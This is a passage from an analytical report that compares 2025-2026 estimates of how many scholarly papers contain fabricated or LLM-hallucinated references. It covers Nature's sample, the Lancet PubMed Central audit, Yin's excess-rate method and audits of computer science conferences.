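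Missed cases could change the estimate more than mistaken verdicts could. Mistaken verdicts can remove at most 65 papers from the count, and reviewers had looked at each one. Missed cases could be anywhere among the other 3,900 or so papers. If 0.5% of those contained an invalid reference that the software had missed, they would add about 20 papers to the sample count and about 34,000 to the total. Five mistaken verdicts would lower the total by less than 9,000.

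If the software found only 55% of the affected papers, which was HalluCiteChecker's detection rate in Badalova and Mayr's test, the corrected total would be about 207,000. This is one way to reach Morley's figure without assuming any difference between publishers.

If a person rather than an AI program caused the invalid reference in one of the 65 papers, that paper still belongs in an estimate of publications with invalid references, but not in an estimate of publications with AI-generated references. Each such paper would lower the AI estimate by 1,750 publications.

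These errors multiply when they occur together. The estimate is about 47,000 affected papers if we use STM's count of 4.2 million publications and assume that the five publishers produced 50% of them, that the rate at other publishers is half as high, and that five of the 65 verdicts were wrong. It rises to about 335,000 if we use Crossref's count of 10.12 million and assume that the five publishers produced 37% of them, that the rate at other publishers is twice as high, and that the team found only 80% of the affected papers. The high estimate is seven times the low one, although none of these assumptions is extreme on its own.

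## How the estimate compares with other counts

Several other teams counted fabricated references in 2026, and their results range from about 0.2% to 5% of recent papers. The 65 cases in Nature's sample give 1.6%, with a confidence interval from 1.28% to 2.07%, so chance explains little of the difference. The teams examined different literatures and did not all count the same thing.

### The *Lancet* audit

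Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026, a month after the Nature article. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the audit covered 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central's open access subset, from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026. These papers contained 125,615,773 references, about 51 each.

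The team checked only the 97.1 million references that had an identifier. Badalova and Mayr say the identifier could be a DOI or a PubMed number, but HealthDay mentions only PubMed numbers. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) also mentions only PubMed numbers, and it lists the exclusion of references without one as a limitation of the audit. The PubMed-only version is therefore more likely.

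CIDRAP gives the fullest account of the checks:

1. The program looked up the identifier and retrieved the record of the paper it belongs to.
2. It compared that record with the reference, using a text-similarity score.
3. References that did not match went through a series of filters to remove false alarms. One filter was an LLM that, according to Retraction Watch, separated real fabrications from differences in formatting, such as informally abbreviated titles.
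4. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

The team called a reference fabricated if none of the four databases had the cited work. If the work existed but the identifier belonged to a different paper, they called it a reference error and left it out of the count.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references, about one in every 24,000 checked. These were in 2,810 papers, of which 2,564 had one or two and 246 had three or more. In the worst case, a 2025 paper on urinary diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

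The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose sixfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and reached one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The "12-fold" rise in many headlines is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers between 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. The Slop News confused the two measures when it wrote that publications with fabricated citations had become 12 times more common.

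### How often the audit was right

CIDRAP reports that the system had a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the references it labelled fabricated really were fabricated. In 林's interview with Topaz, the same figure appears as the system's accuracy, which usually means the share of all verdicts that are correct. It can't mean that for the whole audit, because 9% of 97.1 million verdicts would be almost nine million errors, and the system labelled only 4,046 references as fabricated.

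The Slop News gives a lower figure, reporting that three independent reviewers confirmed about seven in ten of 500 flagged references. Retraction Watch also mentions a validation on 500 records, so this figure and the 91% probably come from the same test. Both could be correct if, for example, the reviewers saw some references that a later filter removed, but none of the accounts includes this detail. The 91% has better support because Topaz gave it in an interview, while the lower figure comes only from an AI newsroom.

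Whether the audit's precision is 91% or 70% makes little difference to the comparison with Nature's count, because either correction lowers the audit's rate and moves it further from Nature's. At 91% precision, about 3,700 of the 4,046 references would actually be fabricated, and at 70%, about 2,800.

Fabrications that the audit missed would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows how many there were. According to Practical Neurology, the validation estimated precision but not recall, which is the share of all fabricated references that the system finds. Measuring recall would have required checking a large random set of references that the system had passed or excluded. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which is known for its systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter also lacked "considerable details about the methods".

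### Why nine papers and not 65

At the audit's rate for 2025, a sample of 4,000 papers should contain

4,000 / 458 ≈ 9

affected papers, give or take three. Nature's team confirmed 65, about seven times as many.

Some of the gap may come from the subjects covered. The audit was limited to biomedicine, while the five publishers in Nature's sample also publish social science, engineering and computer science, and Yin found higher rates in some of these fields. But the differences between fields would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If half of Nature's sample was biomedical and had the audit's rate of 0.22%, the other half would need a rate of about 3%, or 14 times as high. The largest difference between Yin's collections was about ninefold, between biology preprints and SSRN working papers.

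The definition of a fabricated reference probably affects the counts too. The audit counted only references to works that don't exist, so it would have excluded a real title with invented authors. Nature's team may have included such references. In the computing education study *Testing Our Foundations*, only 13 of the 30 hallucinated references would have counted under a rule like the audit's.

LLMs produce many references of this kind. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. GPT-4o, which many authors of 2025 papers could have used, named a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1% of its responses, but got the authors right in only 29.8% of those. About a third of all its responses were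 therefore real papers with wrong authors, which the audit would have passed.

The choice of definition matters even more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025. Sonnet 4.5 invented the whole paper in 13.0% of responses, but in about 55% it named a real paper and got the authors wrong. The models usually kept the correct first author and invented the other authors, so a rule that counts only substantial mismatches would also miss some of these errors.

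The audit's dependence on identifiers may be the most important cause of the gap. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch pointed out that few journals ask authors for PubMed numbers. Publishers or PubMed Central probably add them afterwards, with software that matches each reference to a record. If so, the software should find no match for an invented reference and add no number, and the audit would exclude that reference. The audit would detect only the small and unusual share of fakes to which the software had mistakenly attached another paper's number.

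This fits the later paper by Topaz and colleagues, which describes the fakes found by the audit as nonexistent titles "paired with identifiers that resolve to unrelated papers". It would also mean that the 23% of references the team excluded contain far more than 23% of the fakes. The commenter had not measured this, but gave the example of the *Applied Materials Today* article with at least nine apparently invented references. The article lists a DOI for each of the nine, and none of the DOIs works. The audit would probably have missed these references even if the article had been in PubMed Central.

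Together, moderate versions of these three effects are enough. Suppose that counting wrong authors doubles the number of affected papers, that Nature's broader range of subjects raises the rate by half, and that the identifier rule hides 60% of affected papers, which is a factor of 2.5. Then

2 × 1.5 × 2.5 = 7.5

which is about the size of the gap. These three values are only guesses, so the calculation shows that the two results are compatible but not that either is correct.

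Even at the audit's rate, about 15,000 of 7 million publications would be affected, just enough to support a total in the tens of thousands. If only seven in ten of the audit's verdicts were right, the total would be about 10,700.

### Counting the excess

Yin measured how many references match no known work, then subtracted the number that would have failed to match anyway. This method doesn't require deciding whether any particular reference is fabricated.

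The data consisted of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, for biology; SSRN; and a tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central. The matching had several stages:

1. A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references and left 4.9%.
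2. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that did not seem to be academic works, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. The program extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
4. It looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clear match or if several papers consistently cited a work with that title.

After the third stage, about 1.7 million references remained unmatched, far too many to check by hand. Many had nothing to do with AI. Some failed to match because of formatting problems, and others cited real works that the databases lack.

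Yin therefore used the years before LLMs came into wide use as a baseline. In all four collections, the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. Yin attributes the rise to hallucination:

excess rate = unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs

If 50 in every 10,000 references were unmatched in 2022 and 77 in August 2025 (hypothetical figures), the excess would be 27 in 10,000, or 0.27%. The method cannot show which 27 of the 77 an LLM invented. *Testing Our Foundations* makes the same point about Yin's study and the *Lancet* audit, calling their results "broad estimates" that need careful manual checks before anyone can attribute them to hallucination.

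In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. A projection to the end of the year put the 2025 total for the four collections at 146,932 hallucinated references.

The estimate depends on ordinary errors having stayed at their old level, but they could have risen. For example, authors may cite more software and datasets than they used to, and databases may take months to add new publications, so references to very recent work fail to match. If such changes had added 0.1 percentage points, the PubMed Central excess would fall from 0.27% to 0.17%, but the SSRN figure would hardly change.

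The stable rate before 2023 is some evidence against a large drift of this kind, and so is the link Yin found between hallucinated references and signs of AI-assisted writing. Yin considers the total a lower bound, because the method does not count real titles with false details. It also counts invented works as real if several papers already cite them.

### From references to papers

Yin's figure of 146,932 is for hallucinated references in four collections, while the estimate of more than 110,000 is for publications containing them across the whole literature, so the similarity between the numbers is a coincidence. If each affected paper had two hallucinated references, Yin's total would correspond to about 73,000 papers.

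The percentages are just as easy to confuse. A rate of 0.27% looks much lower than Nature's 1.6% and slightly higher than the *Lancet* audit's 0.22%. But it is a share of references, and a paper has dozens of those. The first step in a conversion is to multiply the rate by the average number of references per paper, which for PubMed Central gives

0.27% × 51.3 ≈ 0.14

excess references per paper, or 14 per 100 papers. The table does the same for all four collections, using each one's average over the whole study period.

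| Collection | Excess rate, August 2025 | References per paper | Excess references per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 80.9 | 17 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 51.3 | 14 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 30.1 | 12 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 63.6 | 121 |

bioRxiv has the lowest rate per reference, but its reference lists are long, so its converted rate per paper is higher than those of PubMed Central and arXiv.

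The last column is still not a percentage of papers, as the 121 for SSRN makes clear. The second step is to divide by the average number of hallucinated references in an affected paper:

share of papers affected = excess references per paper / average number per affected paper

If each affected paper in PubMed Central had one fabricated reference, 14% of papers would be affected. With the *Lancet* audit's average of 1.44 per affected paper, the share would be just under 10%. For the share to be as low as Nature's 1.6%, affected papers would need to average between eight and nine fabricated references, but 91% of those in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two.

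Taken at face value, Yin's rate implies that Nature's count is several times too low. But Yin also directly measured the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference, and that result is much closer to Nature's. The share rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The 2-point rise was probably in PubMed Central, because Yin reports separate rises for lightly and heavily affected papers, and both were smallest there.

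The direct measurement may be lower than the conversion because some papers already had an ordinary unmatched reference, so a hallucinated one added to the count of references but not to the count of papers. The direct figure may also cover a longer period than August 2025, when the rate was near its highest. These explanations could account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

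Yin and the *Lancet* audit both covered the open access papers in PubMed Central, so their rates can be compared using the same conversion. Yin's rate for August 2025 amounts to about 1,400 excess references per 10,000 papers. The audit found 51.3 per 10,000 in the last quarter of that year, when the true rate was probably higher than in August. Yin's method therefore gave a rate about 27 times as high as the audit's.

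Yin's estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is 8,140 hallucinated references, twice as many as the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. Yin's figure must be for the whole archive, because 0.27% of a month's references in the one-tenth sample would be under a thousand.

Differences between fields can't explain the gap between Yin's estimate and the audit's, because the papers come from the same source. Some of Yin's excess may be ordinary errors, but even a tenth of that excess would be more than twice the audit's figure. The audit probably missed most fabricated references, as it would if publishers' software rarely attaches a PubMed number to a fake. Its figure of one in 458 is therefore weak evidence that Nature's rate is too high.

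### Counts from conferences

Computer science conferences are easier to audit than journals because their papers are free to read and mostly cite works that a few databases cover well.

*HalluCitation Matters* examined all 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. From about 742,000 references, it kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences and searched for their titles in four databases. This left 2,950 papers with 4,104 suspect references, which were then checked by hand.

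The team confirmed 295 affected papers. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. In 2025 it was 1.81% at NAACL, 1.91% at ACL and 3.70% at EMNLP, which took place last. Since the team never checked references to other journals and conferences, the true rates must be higher, unless the team mistook many real references for fabricated ones.

A rate of 2.59% in a field that uses LLMs heavily fits reasonably well with 1.6% across all subjects. But the study gives a reason to think Nature's team missed many cases. The table shows how the chance of confirming fabrication in a paper depended on its number of suspect references.

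| Suspect references in the paper | Papers checked | Papers confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |

If the team had checked only the 168 papers with three or more suspect references, they would have confirmed 57% of them, close to the 65 in 100 that DevelopmentCorporate reports for Nature's reviewers. They would also have missed 199 of the 295 affected papers. Nature's reviewers could have missed a similar proportion if they checked only the 100 most suspicious papers and the ranking depended mainly on the number of suspect references.

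Russinovich and colleagues found a higher rate at other conferences. They ran RefChecker on accepted papers from machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and from USENIX Security, a computer security conference. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two references that were likely hallucinated.

Requiring at least two suspect references per paper makes the estimate more reliable than counting papers with one. If the software wrongly rejected one real reference in a thousand, and these errors were independent, 4.9% of sound papers with 50 references would have at least one false alarm, but only 0.12% would have two or more. If 5% of papers were flagged under the two-reference rule, most would therefore be flagged correctly. However, errors tend to cluster in papers that cite unusual sources or have badly formatted reference lists, so the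 share of sound papers wrongly flagged is probably higher than 0.12%.

The company GPTZero found a much lower rate for the same NeurIPS conference. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found at least 100 confirmed hallucinated citations in 51 of them, or 1.1%. A rate of one in twenty would be about 240 of the scanned papers, not counting those with a single hallucinated reference.

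The two counts probably differ because GPTZero checked its flags by hand, while Russinovich and colleagues relied on software and describe their findings as "likely". The definitions don't explain the difference, since both tools treat wrong authors as a sign of a fake. GPTZero also presents its number as a minimum, so the true rate at NeurIPS is probably above 1.1%, but the two results don't show how far above.

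Rates also look lower when a study averages over many years. According to Tay, GhostCite found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security conferences. The papers date from 2020 to 2025, so many came out before ChatGPT existed, and the number with such citations rose by 80.9% in 2025.

Of these studies, *Testing Our Foundations* used the strictest manual check, and it also found a rapid rise. At the Technical Symposium, a large annual computing education conference, the number of hallucinated references went from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

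The table lists the main counts, with the unit each one uses and the direction in which it is most likely to be wrong.

| Count | Unit | Corpus | What counts | Rate | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature and Grounded AI | Papers | About 4,000 publications from five publishers, 2025 | Works that do not seem to exist; rule on wrong authors unknown | 1.6% | Too low if reviewers checked only 100 papers |
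| *Lancet* audit | Papers | Open access papers in PubMed Central, 2025 | Works in none of four databases, if the reference has an identifier | 0.22% | Much too low |
| Yin | References | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the pre-LLM baseline | 0.27% | Too high if ordinary errors rose; too low for real titles with false details |
| Yin | References | SSRN, August 2025 | Same as above | 1.91% | Same, but a rise in ordinary errors matters less |
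| *HalluCitation Matters* | Papers | Three computational linguistics conferences, 2025 | Works not found, or similar to a real one with two key details wrong | 2.59% | Too low |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Papers with at least two | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists | About 5% | Too high if software errors cluster; too low as a share of papers with at least one |
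| GPTZero | Papers | NeurIPS, 2025 | Fake references confirmed by hand | 1.1% | Too low |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Papers | Technical Symposium, 2026 | No valid record, and details that are demonstrably false | 2.3% | Too low |
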